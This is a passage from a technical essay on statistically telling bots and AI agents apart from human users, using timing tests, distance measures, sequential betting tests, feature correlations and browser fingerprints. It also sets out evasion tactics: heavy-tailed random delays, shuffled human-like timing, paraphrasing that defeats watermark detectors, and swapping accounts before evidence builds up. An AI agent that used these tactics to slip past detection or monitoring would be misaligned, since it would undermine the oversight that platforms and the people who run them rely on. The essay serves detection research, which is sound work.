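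The replaying bots had the opposite weakness. They mixed phrases from real users into their advertising, so their message sizes closely resembled people's, and neither size test caught any of them. But they sent their messages on a timer, and each timing test caught all of them. Flagging every sample that failed at least one of the four tests caught all 419 bot samples and wrongly flagged 17 of the 1,713 human ones (1.0%). Each kind of bot imitated one feature but neglected another, a weakness that matters more as a detector adds features.

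The researchers also trained a text classifier on the August logs. It caught one of the 40 replay samples in November, when these bots were new, and all 40 after retraining. The timing tests caught them without retraining, because their cutoffs came from human records alone.

The perfect score on 419 samples is limited evidence. The samples came from only 14 types of bot, so many repeat the same software, and we can infer little from the 30 samples of triggered bots about other programs that respond to people. There is also no sign that the bots' makers knew of the entropy tests. Because only low scores counted as suspicious, a bot that spaced its messages using human delays in shuffled order would probably have passed both timing tests.

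### Adding random delays to game bots

Chen and colleagues went a step further and simulated what would happen if bot makers responded to the detector. They recorded 206 hours of Ragnarok Online traffic from two families of bots and four human players, two of whom were evidently the researchers themselves. One of their tests looked for commands that the player's computer sent either within 10 milliseconds of a message from the game server or at regularly spaced times after it. Another used the index of dispersion:

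I(t) = variance of the number of messages sent in a period of length t ÷ mean of that number

For a Poisson process the index is 1 at every t. The bots' traffic was smoothest over periods of about half a second to two seconds, so their index dipped there, while the index for most human players kept rising beyond one second. The researchers attributed the bots' smoothness to the loop in which a bot reads the game's state and acts. When they flagged only traffic that failed both tests, using 10,000 messages at a time, they classified 90% of the records correctly and flagged no human player. With only four players, though, the true false-positive rate could be far from zero.

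Random delays weaken the test of response times because they blur the regular spacing that the test relies on. They had much less effect on the index of dispersion. Adding delays from a uniform or an exponential distribution to one bot's recorded traffic made the dip in the index shallower or moved it, but did not remove it. The delays also made the traffic smoother overall, which made the bot easier to recognize with another test.

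Heavy-tailed delays worked much better and made the dip insignificant, but the bot then needed about four times as long to complete the same tasks. Sending commands on a schedule unrelated to the server's messages could also remove the dip, but the bot would then have to fill some of its turns with pointless actions. Chen and colleagues regarded the slowdown as a partial victory, since a bot that earns a quarter as much does less damage to the game. A similar slowdown would hardly affect a program that makes three payments a day.

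### Irregular timing and the agents of Moltbook

Irregular timing is not reliable evidence of a person, even though regular timing is a sign of a program. Two studies of Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, show why. The agents are programs in which a language model decides what to write, but their owners can also tell them to post at any moment.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate posts that agents made on their own from posts that people had prompted. Agents on the forum typically run on a "heartbeat", a timer that wakes them at set intervals of, according to Li, at least four hours. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals and that human intervention would disturb the rhythm. From two weeks of data, Li calculated the coefficient of variation (CV) of the gaps between posts for the 9,838 agents with at least five posts.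 Li classed the 15.3% of these agents with a CV below 0.5 as autonomous, the 54.8% with a CV above 1 as influenced by people, and the rest as ambiguous.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 days of activity and calculated the CV for the 100 most active agents still running at the end. Ninety-nine were irregular, with a CV above 0.7, but no person could have kept up their pace. The busiest agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, and 26% of all gaps across the 100 agents were under one second. The paper concludes that these agents worked in automated bursts separated by idle periods, like the program that acts ten times and then stops for eight hours.

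They also pooled all 545,833 gaps and found that these did not fit an exponential distribution (D = 0.42). This is weaker evidence of bursts than the CVs of individual agents or the many gaps under a second. If some agents are faster than others, the pooled gaps will not be exponential even if each agent's own gaps are.

The findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Li used only posts and included every agent with at least five, many of which posted a few times a day. Zerhoudi and colleagues combined posts with comments and selected the most active agents. Li excluded comments because agents can write them in response to others at any time, and because four accounts had produced 32% of all comments in the first part of the study. Those accounts published nearly everything on a single day, often commenting on the same post within seconds of one another. Li attributes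 them to scripts, so Li's data include accounts that were both irregular and automated.

Li also uses "human influence" narrowly, to mean that a person affected when an agent posted. The agent may still have written the text. A bank that wants to know whether a program operates an account would count such an agent as automated with or without that influence.

The CV is doubtful even as a measure of influence. An agent that wakes every four hours may post less often, because it decides each time whether it has anything to post. If it posts with probability p at each waking, independently of the previous ones, the CV of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − p). This is below 0.5 only if the agent posts at more than three-quarters of its wakings. An agent that posts at one waking in four has a CV of 0.87 and is classed as ambiguous even with no human involvement.

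Li's main check used a security shutdown that took the forum offline for about 44 hours, after which people had to log their agents in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li concluded that agents under human influence had returned first. But Li also reports that the share of regular agents rose to 47.9% over the three days after the restart, and attributes this to agents on a heartbeat resuming before people did. Both figures could be correct because they cover different periods, but the explanations contradict each other.

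The shutdown may also have created some of the irregularity it was meant to validate. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for the full two weeks, except for a 44-hour gap while the forum was offline, would have a CV of about 1.02, just enough for Li to class it as influenced by people. With 24 four-hour gaps and the same interruption, its CV would be about 1.4. Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second but mentions no correction for the shutdown. Without a correction, agents that were active before the shutdown and soon after it would tend to look irregular whoever controlled them.

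Li found no association between timing and either the content of posts or the kind of Twitter account that owned the agent. Li also did not know any agent's true mode of operation. The shutdown is therefore the main, though weak, evidence for the classification.

Automated accounts on other platforms have also posted at irregular intervals. *Discovery of the Twitter Bursty Botnet* (Echeverria, Besel and Zhou, 2017) describes automated accounts that posted in a burst soon after creation and then stopped. Chu and colleagues noticed that Twitter bots posted more often than people while active but tended to go dormant for long periods.

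Irregular timing is evidence of a person only to the extent that people are irregular more often than programs. If every person is irregular and so are 99% of the programs a website faces, as among the busiest Moltbook agents, the likelihood ratio of program to person is 0.99, and an irregular record barely changes the website's estimate of whether the actor is human. Regular timing is still evidence of a program, because few people act at fixed intervals for long.

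## How long to watch

None of the timing tests above can judge an account from a few actions. How long the bank must watch depends on how closely the program's behavior resembles a person's and on how much new evidence each session adds. Two groups of researchers disputed both points in 2023, in papers on AI-generated text that give the clearest statement of the opposing arguments about imitation.

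### The 2023 dispute over AI-written text

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, argued that detection gets harder as language models improve. They proved that AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2, which follows from the TV limit on power. On a graph of power against the false-positive rate, the highest possible curve starts at a power of TV, rises at 45 degrees and reaches 1 at a false-positive rate of 1 − TV. The region above the curve is a right triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2, and subtracting that from 1 gives the bound.

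With a TV of 0.2, no detector can have an AUC above 0.68, and an AUC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. This limit seriously constrains detectors only if TV is small. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that TV shrinks as models improve, and supported this with two experiments. In one, they trained models of increasing size on an artificial language simple enough to calculate TV exactly, and TV fell as the models grew. In the other, they compared real web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model. To make the estimate feasible, they sorted all tokens (words or parts of words) into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. TV again fell with model size. But grouping tokens can only hide differences, so TV between the full texts may have been much larger.

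Chakraborty and colleagues replied that the same theorem allows good detection when the detector has many texts from one source. The detector can then use the total variation distance (TV) between whole records instead of single texts. If the texts are independent and the two distributions differ at all, this TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of texts grows.

The proof uses the overlap between two distributions, which equals 1 − TV. To calculate it, take the smaller of the two probabilities of each possible record and add up the results. As Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains, half the overlap is the lowest average error any detector can achieve when people and programs are equally common. The smaller of two numbers a and b is never more than a^λ × b^(1−λ), for any λ between 0 and 1. If m is the probability of an observation under the program and h is its probability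 among people, then

overlap ≤ Σ m^λ h^(1−λ)

Probabilities of independent observations multiply, so the sum for a record of n observations is the sum for one observation raised to the power n. The tightest limit comes from the λ that makes the sum smallest. Chernoff information is minus the logarithm of that smallest sum:

C = −log (min over λ of Σ m^λ h^(1−λ))

The overlap after n observations is therefore at most e^(−nC), so TV is at least 1 − e^(−nC). In the long run, no detector's two error rates can both fall at an exponential rate faster than C.

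In the bank's opening table, where 30% of the program's delays and 20% of people's are short, the smallest sum is 0.990 and C is 0.010. Each additional delay lowers the upper limit on the overlap by about 1%. The TV is 0.1 for one delay and at least 0.89 for 218 independent delays.

Chakraborty and colleagues also assume that the best detector reaches the AUC ceiling. It usually doesn't, as the opening table showed, but their conclusion still holds because the best AUC is always at least ½ + TV/2 and so approaches 1 as TV does.

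Schnell finds no contradiction between the two papers. One describes what happens as the distributions move closer together, and the other describes how more evidence helps detect the difference that remains. Both groups also tested paraphrased AI text. Sadasivan and colleagues found that repeated paraphrasing could cut a watermark detector's detection rate from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a false-positive rate of 1% on passages of about 300 tokens. Chakraborty and colleagues, using a different detector, found that paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15% but that longer texts still improved it.

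### Why the same TV can take 22 actions or 160

Chakraborty and colleagues state that detection requires on the order of 1/TV² samples, but their proof shows only that this many are enough. The detector in the proof uses the event whose probability differs most between the two distributions, counts how often it occurs in the record, and sets the cutoff halfway between the two expected counts. A detector that uses the full likelihood ratio may need far fewer samples.

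For fixed error rates, the number needed is on the order of 1/H², where H² is the squared Hellinger distance:

H² = Σ (√m − √h)²

For similar distributions, the squared Hellinger distance (H²) is of the same order as Chernoff information. *Communication-constrained hypothesis testing* (2022) gives the inequality TV² ≤ H² ≤ 2TV, where TV is the total variation distance. The number of observations needed to tell the two distributions apart therefore ranges from order 1/TV to order 1/TV², depending on the pair. For a TV of 0.1, this is roughly 10 to 100 observations, multiplied by a factor that depends on the error rates.

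These three programs each have a TV distance of 0.1 from people on a single action. The table shows how many independent actions the bank needs to catch at least 90% of each.

| How the program differs from people | At a 1% false-positive rate | At a 0.01% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of its actions are of a kind people never perform | 22 | 22 |
| It never performs an action that makes up 10% of people's | 44 | 88 |
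| 30% of its delays are short and 20% long, the reverse of people's 20% and 30% | about 160 | about 310 |

In the first row, a single action impossible for a person proves a program is at work, so the bank only has to wait for one. In the second, the bank has to wait until the absence of an action would be very surprising in a person, and a stricter false-positive rate means a longer wait. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) uses a similar pair of distributions to show that exchanging the two hypotheses can change the number of observations needed. It derives a formula for that number when the error rates are unequal, accurate up to a constant factor. *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (2025) gives a shorter proof with explicit constants, where the upper limit is about four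 times the lower.

A mimic therefore gains more by avoiding rare, telltale actions than by perfecting common ones. If it has removed them all, the bank can rely only on slight differences in how often actions occur, which provide evidence most slowly.

### A mimic with an AUC of 0.70 per session

Suppose a detector gives each session a score, and the scores of people and of programs follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. The separation d is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

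AUC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

and an AUC of 0.70 corresponds to a separation of 0.74. Adding up the scores of n independent sessions multiplies the distance between the averages by n, but it multiplies the standard deviation only by √n. The separation is then 0.74 × √n.

| Independent sessions | AUC | Power at a 1% false-positive rate | Power at a 0.01% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 6% | 0.1% |
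| 10 | 0.95 | 51% | 8% |
| 20 | 0.99 | 84% | 34% |
| 24 | 0.995 | 90% | 47% |
| 46 | over 0.999 | over 99% | 91% |

After ten sessions, the bank reaches an AUC of 0.95 but still misses half the mimics at a false-positive rate of 1% and 92% of them at 0.01%. More sessions fix this fairly quickly. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% takes less than twice as many sessions, 46 instead of 24.

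The bank needs more sessions to detect a closer imitation, and halving the separation quadruples the number. At a false-positive rate of 1%, catching 90% of mimics takes 102 sessions if the AUC per session is 0.60. If it is 0.52, catching them takes about 2,590 sessions, which is about fifty years of activity for a customer who logs in once a week.

In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment on real text, a simple classifier's AUC rose from 73% to 97% when it was trained on pairs of passages instead of single ones. Under the normal model, a second independent passage would raise 73% to only about 81%. The rest of the gain probably came from something else, such as training on the pairs, so the experiment is weak evidence for how fast evidence accumulates across independent samples.

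### When more sessions add less evidence

These calculations depend on strong assumptions. Garland points out that Chakraborty and colleagues' result for multiple samples assumes that both distributions are known and the samples are independent. Sessions from the same account are rarely independent. Someone may be in a hurry all day, for example, in which case a second session that day adds little information to the first.

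If successive scores have a correlation of ρ, and the correlation fades to ρ², ρ³ and so on at longer distances, their average is about as precise as the average of

n × (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

independent scores. This number is the effective sample size. With a correlation of 0.8, 200 observations are worth about 22. For the mimic with an AUC of 0.70, the bank would need 216 sessions instead of 24. The formula applies to detectors that add up scores. A detector that also models the order of sessions can do better if people and programs differ in how their sessions depend on one another.

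Differences between people cause a lasting correlation between each person's session scores. If these differences make up a fifth of the variance in session scores, among both mimics and people, the AUC of the summed score can't exceed 0.88 in this example, however long the bank watches.

Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to dependent texts by dividing the record into groups, with dependence only within each group. Their bound treats the total dependence as fixed while the record grows, but if the record consists of many similar groups, the total grows in proportion to its length. With a TV of 0.1 and texts that depend on each other in pairs, the proof then works only if the dependence is weaker than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Detection is still possible with stronger dependence, because the bank can treat each pair as a single observation and apply the theorem for independent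 observations.

A longer record can't make the best detector worse, but Schnell notes that its error need not fall to zero. Suppose an operator's program behaves exactly like people on a third of its accounts and differently on the others. The total variation distance (TV) between complete human and program records then can't exceed two-thirds, so at a false-positive rate of 1% the bank can't catch more than about 68% of the operator's accounts, however long it watches.

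Accounts run jointly by a person and a program also take longer to recognize. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) adapts Chakraborty and colleagues' bound to machine-generated text that is partly human-like. If half the sequences are human-like, the same guarantee requires four times as many sequences.

People's habits change over time, which limits how far back useful evidence goes. The bank has to compare each old session with human records from the same period. Mimicry programs change too, and sessions from a new version may add little evidence to a score tuned to an old one.

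An operator can also replace an account before the evidence builds up. If a mimic abandons each account after ten sessions, the bank's test has at most 51% power at a 1% false-positive rate (the table's second row), unless the bank can link the new account to the old one.

Watching longer does not help if the actor's behavior exactly matches the human distribution. The Chernoff information between the two distributions is then 0, so they still overlap completely after a thousand independent sessions.

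### Patterns that short records cannot show

The calculations so far treat a long record as many copies of a short one, but a long record can also contain patterns that a short one doesn't. For example, five minutes of a game bot fighting monsters and collecting items may look just like a person playing, and the bot may stand out only because it does the same thing all week.

Lee, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *You Are a Game Bot!*, used this repetition to detect bots in three Korean online games: Lineage, Aion and Blade & Soul. They divided a week of each character's log into periods of five minutes and counted how often each type of action occurred in each period. Then they reduced the counts for each period to a single number, the cosine similarity between the list of counts and a list made up entirely of ones. This number is 1 if every type of action is equally common and lower if a few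 types dominate. If σ is the standard deviation of these numbers over the week, then

self-similarity = 1 − σ ÷ 2

A character that divides its time in the same way in every period has a σ of 0 and a self-similarity of 1. The lowest possible self-similarity is about 0.75, because numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation much above 0.5.

To test the measure, employees of the game company invisibly watched characters and labeled each one as a bot or a person. The researchers kept only the labels that all the observers agreed on.

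| Game | Bots | People | AUC of self-similarity alone | AUC with other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage | 128 | 149 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Aion | 186 | 160 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Blade & Soul | 131 | 129 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

One feature computed over a week separated most bots from people in all three games. The samples were small, and leaving out characters the observers disagreed about probably made the task easier. The company also used the system on live games and blocked more than 15,000 bot users.

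Despite its name, the measure σ doesn't depend on the order of the five-minute periods. It also doesn't depend on which actions a character performs, provided the proportions are the same, so ten attacks and one trade score the same as ten trades and one attack. A program could therefore raise σ without behaving like a person in any other respect. Lee and colleagues argue that adding a little randomness would not help a bot much, because its most frequent actions dominate the measure.

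The researchers chose a week partly for convenience, since the games closed for maintenance every Wednesday. AUC was highest with five days of data, though the difference was small. On one newly opened server, the system missed a large number of bots that played less than 10 hours a week. The average bot played about 160, and the shorter records contained too little repetition to stand out. The system could also miss people who played for several hours a day and then left a bot running, because over a week their own play diluted the bot's. When the researchers examined one such player in shorter windows, self-similarity sometimes rose above the threshold. A bank that suspects an account is shared by a person and a bot should therefore test short stretches as well as the whole record.

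Lee and colleagues also had to deal with drift, because both the games and the bots changed. Their system regularly measured the correlation between players' new bot probabilities and their previous ones. When the correlation left its usual range, the system retrained the detector on freshly labeled players, and it alerted the operators if the new version's AUC was below 0.9.

Human behavior also changes within a single session. In *Measuring bot and human behavioral dynamics*, Pozzana and Ferrara (2018) analyzed tweets from the two weeks before the final round of the 2017 French presidential election. They compared 13,000 human sessions with 1,500 bot sessions, each 20 to 25 tweets long. A new session began when a user posted after at least an hour of silence. Over a session, people retweeted and replied more, mentioned more users and wrote less text per tweet. Bots showed none of these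 trends. Pozzana and Ferrara suggest that people tire and that reading other users' posts draws them into conversation.

These trends are averages over thousands of sessions, so a single account would probably need many long sessions before the trends showed up reliably. The bot and human labels came from another detector, Botometer, which used no information about sessions and so can't have created the trends by itself.

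Pozzana and Ferrara then trained classifiers on a different set of accounts, labeled by hand, to decide whether a bot or a person had written each tweet. In cross-validation, the average AUC was between 81% and 86%. They also report an AUC of 97%, but they got it by testing their best classifiers on data that included the training tweets. The same flaw affects their estimate that session features added 14 percentage points. One of those features was the session's ID number, so a classifier might also have recognized sessions from its training data. The evidence for the trends themselves is stronger than the evidence that they help detect bots.

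A program could reproduce an average trend once its designer knew about it, for example by shortening its posts as a session went on. It is harder to reproduce every such trend and how each one varies between sessions, and longer records give the bank more trends to check.

### Checking an account continuously

Everything above assumes that the bank decides in advance how many sessions to collect and tests the account once. But it would rather check after every session and act as soon as the evidence is strong. Repeating an ordinary test this way produces far too many false positives.

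*Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gives a simple example. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts, and a website accuses an author as soon as the detector flags one of their texts. After T independent texts, the probability of accusing a human author is 1 − 0.99^T, which is 63% for 100 texts. Retesting the whole record after each text raises the false-positive rate more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data. But a conventional test repeated at a fixed 1% level will still flag almost every human author eventually.

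A sequential test controls the false-positive rate over all checks together. Suppose the bank starts at 1 and multiplies by the likelihood ratio of each new delay. With the figures in the opening table, the average ratio among people is

0.2 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.67 = 1

The product therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, rising and falling while its expected value stays at 1. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that such a quantity ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If a gambler could start with 1 and reach 100 more than 1% of the time, stopping there would give an average above 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The bank can therefore check the product after every delay, flag the account when the product reaches 100, and still wrongly flag at most 1% of human customers.

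In this example, the product reaches 100 when the account has had 12 more short delays than long ones. The probability that a person ever reaches that point is (2/3)^12, or 0.8%, even if the bank watches forever. The program reaches it after 120 delays on average. A fixed test with the same false-positive rate needs about 160 delays to catch 90% of programs. The sequential test is often faster, but it has caught only about 78% of programs by the 160th delay. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) describes the same disadvantage for this kind of test in general, which at any given number of observations is usually much less powerful than the best test designed for that number.

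Chen and Wang's version doesn't require known distributions. At each step it takes one new text from the suspect source and one from a collection of human texts, and calculates the difference between their detector scores. It then bets part of its imaginary wealth on that difference, choosing the size and direction of the bet from earlier results:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 − bet × (score of human text − score of suspect text))

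If both sources have the same average score, the bet is fair and Ville's inequality applies. If the averages differ, the betting rule adjusts to bet in the right direction, and the wealth grows.

The method was tested on 500 news articles about the 2024 Olympics and on imitations by three Google language models. With the right settings supplied, it identified the machine source after about 100 texts on average using the best scores, and its false-positive rate stayed below the chosen level. When it had to estimate the settings from the first few texts, it needed around 300 texts with most scores. With some scores it also exceeded the permitted false-positive rate, because it had underestimated how large the differences could be. Repeated conventional tests on separate batches were often faster, usually identifying the source after the first batch, but they did not control the false-positive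 rate.

The basic test would eventually flag a real person whose average score differs from the reference collection's, so Chen and Wang allow a difference of up to ε in either direction. This keeps the test from flagging ordinary variation between authors, but also from flagging a mimic whose average score stays within ε of the reference. In the version with the right settings, ε was the actual difference between the two human collections, which a bank would have to estimate from its human baseline. The guarantee also covers only the average score, so a program could match that average while differing in every other way.

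Several later papers relax parts of this method. Chen and Wang's *Optimistic Interior Point Methods for Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2025) allows larger bets than the original rule, which speeds up detection when human and machine scores overlap heavily. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, convert any fixed-length test into one that allows continuous checking. A bank that had planned a test of 24 sessions could calculate after each session how likely the finished test would be to flag the account if a person produced the remaining sessions, and stop as soon as that probability passed a threshold. Holmes and Walker report that their method has close to the best possible power and needs far fewer observations when the null hypothesis is false.

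*E-valuator* (Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that doesn't require scores to be independent, because it uses the likelihood ratio of the entire sequence of scores so far. The test monitors AI agents to predict whether a task will end in a wrong answer, but the same statistics apply to detecting automated accounts. To use it, a bank would have to estimate the joint distribution of score sequences. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that using estimated ratios weakens the guarantee on false positives. The false-positive rate then stays below the chosen level only with high probability, since an unlucky set of calibration records can push it higher.

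*Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) starts from a classifier trained on past records. The classifier labels each new observation, and the test bets on the labels. With two sources, the test keeps its false-positive rate and eventually catches every program, as long as the classifier is right more than half the time about each source. The test also tolerates a limited mismatch between old and new data, and the paper extends it to detect when a stream changes its source, as when an account changes hands. The guarantee assumes that a person's sessions follow the same distribution as the human training data. If the classifier calls most of an unusual customer's sessions automated, the test will eventually flag that customer too.

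Watermarks avoid the need for a human baseline. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the maker of a language model builds into its output. A tester with the secret key knows how often the pattern should appear by chance in anyone's writing. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) presents a watermark test that stays valid under continuous checking and still works when people have edited part of the text. *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) develops a version that reads the text only once. A bank could use the same approach only if the makers of automated actors agreed to mark their programs' actions, and the operator of a mimic has a strong incentive to choose an unmarked program.

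## Combining many features

Besides watching longer, the bank can measure more features of each session. The chat bots that copied the length of people's messages but sent them on a timer matched one feature and neglected another. A more careful mimic might match every feature the bank measures separately and still fail, because the features of a person's session depend on one another.

### Two features that each look perfect

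Suppose the bank records the size of each payment and the time the customer takes to confirm it. People tend to take longer over larger payments. After rescaling, both features in people's records are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. A mimic draws sizes and times from the same two distributions, but independently of each other.

No test of a single feature can detect this mimic, because the total variation distance (TV) is 0 for both size and time. A test of the two features together can, because size and time fall on the same side of their averages in 70% of people's payments but only 50% of the mimic's. The ratio is much larger for some rare combinations. For example, 2.5% of the mimic's payments but only 0.17% of people's are at least one standard deviation larger than average and confirmed at least one standard deviation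 faster than average.

The likelihood ratio combines all these differences. For a payment with size x and time y, the logarithm of its probability among people divided by its probability under the mimic is

−½ ln(1 − ρ²) − (x² − 2ρxy + y²) ÷ (2(1 − ρ²)) + (x² + y²) ÷ 2

where ρ is the correlation among people. Over people's payments, x² and y² average 1 and xy averages ρ. The last two terms then average −1 and +1 and cancel, which leaves

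D = −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

For a correlation of 0.6, D is 0.22 nats per payment (a nat is the unit of evidence with natural logarithms). By the Chernoff–Stein lemma, the lowest possible miss rate at a fixed false-positive rate shrinks roughly as e^(−nD) as the number of payments n grows. This is because a typical human record of n payments is about e^(nD) times as probable among people as under the mimic, so the mimic rarely produces one like it. To first order, the miss rate falls to about 1% after about 20 payments, when e^(−0.22n) is close to 0.01.

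That estimate is optimistic for short records because it ignores the extra payments needed to keep the false-positive rate low. With the actual distribution of the likelihood ratio and a false-positive rate of 1%, the test catches about 84% of such mimics after 20 payments, 90% after 24, and 99% after about 42. A mimic that could pass every single-feature test indefinitely would still fail a test of feature pairs within a few dozen payments.

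The correlation between payment size and time taken has to hold within each person's record to expose a mimic that draws the two independently. If customers who make large payments also tend to be slow, pooled records will show a correlation even if no customer takes longer over a large payment than a small one. A mimic that draws sizes and times independently around one plausible customer's averages would then behave just as that customer does.

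The number of pairs grows quickly, from 190 for twenty features to 1,225 for fifty, and matching all of them is still not enough. Suppose a human record contains three yes-or-no features, each true half the time, and the third is true exactly when the first two differ. Any two of these features are independent, yet people produce only four of the eight possible combinations. A mimic that draws the three features independently matches each feature and each pair, but half of its records are combinations that people never produce.

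### Impossible combinations in real traffic

Something similar happens with browser fingerprints, the attributes a browser reports about itself and its device, such as fonts, memory and number of processor cores. For *FP-Inconsistent* (2024), Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues bought visits to their own website from 20 services that advertised realistic, undetectable traffic. The site received 507,080 requests over three months in 2023. Two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD, flagged 55% and 47% of them, respectively.

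The bots had altered their fingerprints, often making one attribute contradict another. To find the contradictions, the researchers counted how many combinations of values each pair of attributes produced. Real devices come in a limited number of configurations, so a pair with far more combinations than expected probably included impossible ones. Rules based on these pairs, and on attributes that changed implausibly over time, reduced evasion of DataDome by 48% and of BotD by 45%. They also wrongly flagged about 3% of real users' traffic, three times the false-positive rate in the bank's examples.

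Two features that are unremarkable alone can also contradict each other, as when an actor's behavior doesn't match the software it reports. In Wang's study, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted text with Ctrl+V, the shortcut for other systems.

Disguises can create such contradictions. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six AI agents to websites with various defenses. They could distinguish all six from people by network and browser attributes alone, and anti-detection settings often made the agents easier to detect. Google's reCAPTCHA let two agents through with their normal settings but blocked both when the anti-detection settings were on. The researchers suspect that one agent's altered browser properties had become inconsistent, and for the other they point to network addresses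 that Google already distrusted. Their human baseline was their own browsing on two computers, so the study can't show how many ordinary users would also look inconsistent.

### When features overlap

The argument that many features expose any imitation assumes that each feature adds new evidence. Suppose a program differs from people by 0.3 standard deviations on each of twenty features. Each feature alone is almost useless, with an AUC of 0.58. If the features are independent, their squared separations add, and the combined separation is 0.3 × √20 = 1.34 standard deviations.

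But the features of a session often have a common cause. Someone in a hurry types faster, clicks sooner and leaves earlier. If every pair among d features has a correlation of ρ, and the program differs from people by δ in the same direction on each, the combined separation is

δ × √(d ÷ (1 + (d − 1)ρ))

With a correlation of 0.5 between features, the twenty together give a separation of only 0.41, because half of each feature's variance is common to all twenty and averaging can't remove it. The bank can't raise the separation above 0.3 ÷ √0.5, or about 0.42, by adding more features of this kind.

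| Features used | Combined separation | AUC for one session | Power for one session at a 1% false-positive rate | Independent sessions needed for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.30 | 0.58 | 2% | 145 |
| Twenty, independent | 1.34 | 0.83 | 16% | 8 |
| Twenty, correlated at 0.5, all shifted the same way | 0.41 | 0.62 | 3% | 76 |
| Twenty, correlated at 0.5, half shifted up and half down | 1.90 | 0.91 | 33% | 4 |

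The table assumes that the program's features are correlated in the same way as people's. The program in the third row resembles a person in a slight hurry, as many people are. The program in the last row is fast on half the features and slow on the other half. People rarely show that pattern, so the correlation helps the bank detect the program. A mimic can therefore be wrong about every feature and stay hard to detect, provided its errors look like ordinary human variation.

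### Many dimensions, few people

Each extra feature also makes the human baseline harder to estimate. For twenty features that follow normal distributions, the bank must estimate 20 averages, 20 variances and 190 correlations, or 230 values in total. For fifty features, the total is 1,325.

Suppose the bank has one record from each of 30 people. It estimates these quantities, measures how far each new account lies from the average, and flags accounts beyond the distance that only 1% of people would exceed if the estimates were exact. With twenty features, it will flag about 82% of real customers. With records from 400 people, it will flag about 2%. In a small sample, some combination of features will by chance vary very little, so the detector measures ordinary new values of that combination as far from the average. With twenty features and 20 people or fewer, at least one combination doesn't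 vary at all.

The bank can get back to 1% by raising the cutoff, but it will then catch fewer programs. Even if it knows exactly how a program's averages differ from people's, estimating the correlations from n people leaves, on average, only a fraction

(n − d + 1) ÷ n

of the squared separation. With 30 people and twenty features this is 37%, which reduces a separation of 1.34 to about 0.8. To keep half, the bank needs about twice as many people as features.

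These are numbers of people, not recordings, and Wang's 546 human recordings came from only 56 students. The formula doesn't apply directly to that study because Wang used decision trees, which don't have to estimate every correlation.

Dropping features can even improve a detector. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* reports that removing eight of 17 behavioral features, one at a time, raised the F1 score from 0.987 to 0.996. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The paper attributes the gain to less overfitting to chance patterns in the training data. The evidence is thin, because the gain amounts to about four of some 460 test sessions, and the researchers chose which feature to remove by its effect on those same sessions. It is clearer that most of the features were redundant, since two were enough to catch every agent.

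### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang's May 2026 study shows how large the differences between people and current agents can be. Seven browsing agents performed 1,000 runs each, and a classifier judged whether a run came from a person or a particular agent. It had an F1 of 0.999 using 50 behavioral features, but only 0.82 using 418 browser and device features, because several agents shared the same browser fingerprint.

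Single features already separated the groups almost completely. Every agent's pointer jumped straight to each target instead of moving continuously. Some agents pasted their text or filled in fields directly, and those that pressed keys left less than a hundredth of a second between keystrokes on average. People were far slower and more variable. The result is therefore weak evidence that many small differences add up, because the classifier could rely on large ones.

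Cloudflare's free bot detection caught one of the seven agents. Its task was harder than that of Wang's classifier, which had trained on all seven. The agent it caught, Manus, is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognized it because the agent identified itself.

Wang also tested the classifier on a task missing from its training data. With behavior alone, F1 fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. This score also counts confusion between agents, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier mistook an agent for a person. With browser features added, F1 stayed between 0.93 and 0.97. But the researchers ran the local agents on three of their own computers, while the students used different ones, so the browser features may partly have identified the researchers' computers.

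*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also found behavior more revealing than software. The study recorded 30 people and six agents, with 30 runs per agent, on a website with seven short tasks. Behavioral features were enough to classify every run correctly. In a test that also included three conventional web crawlers, request timing alone gave an F1 score of 0.85, encryption settings alone 0.74, and web request headers alone 0.79.

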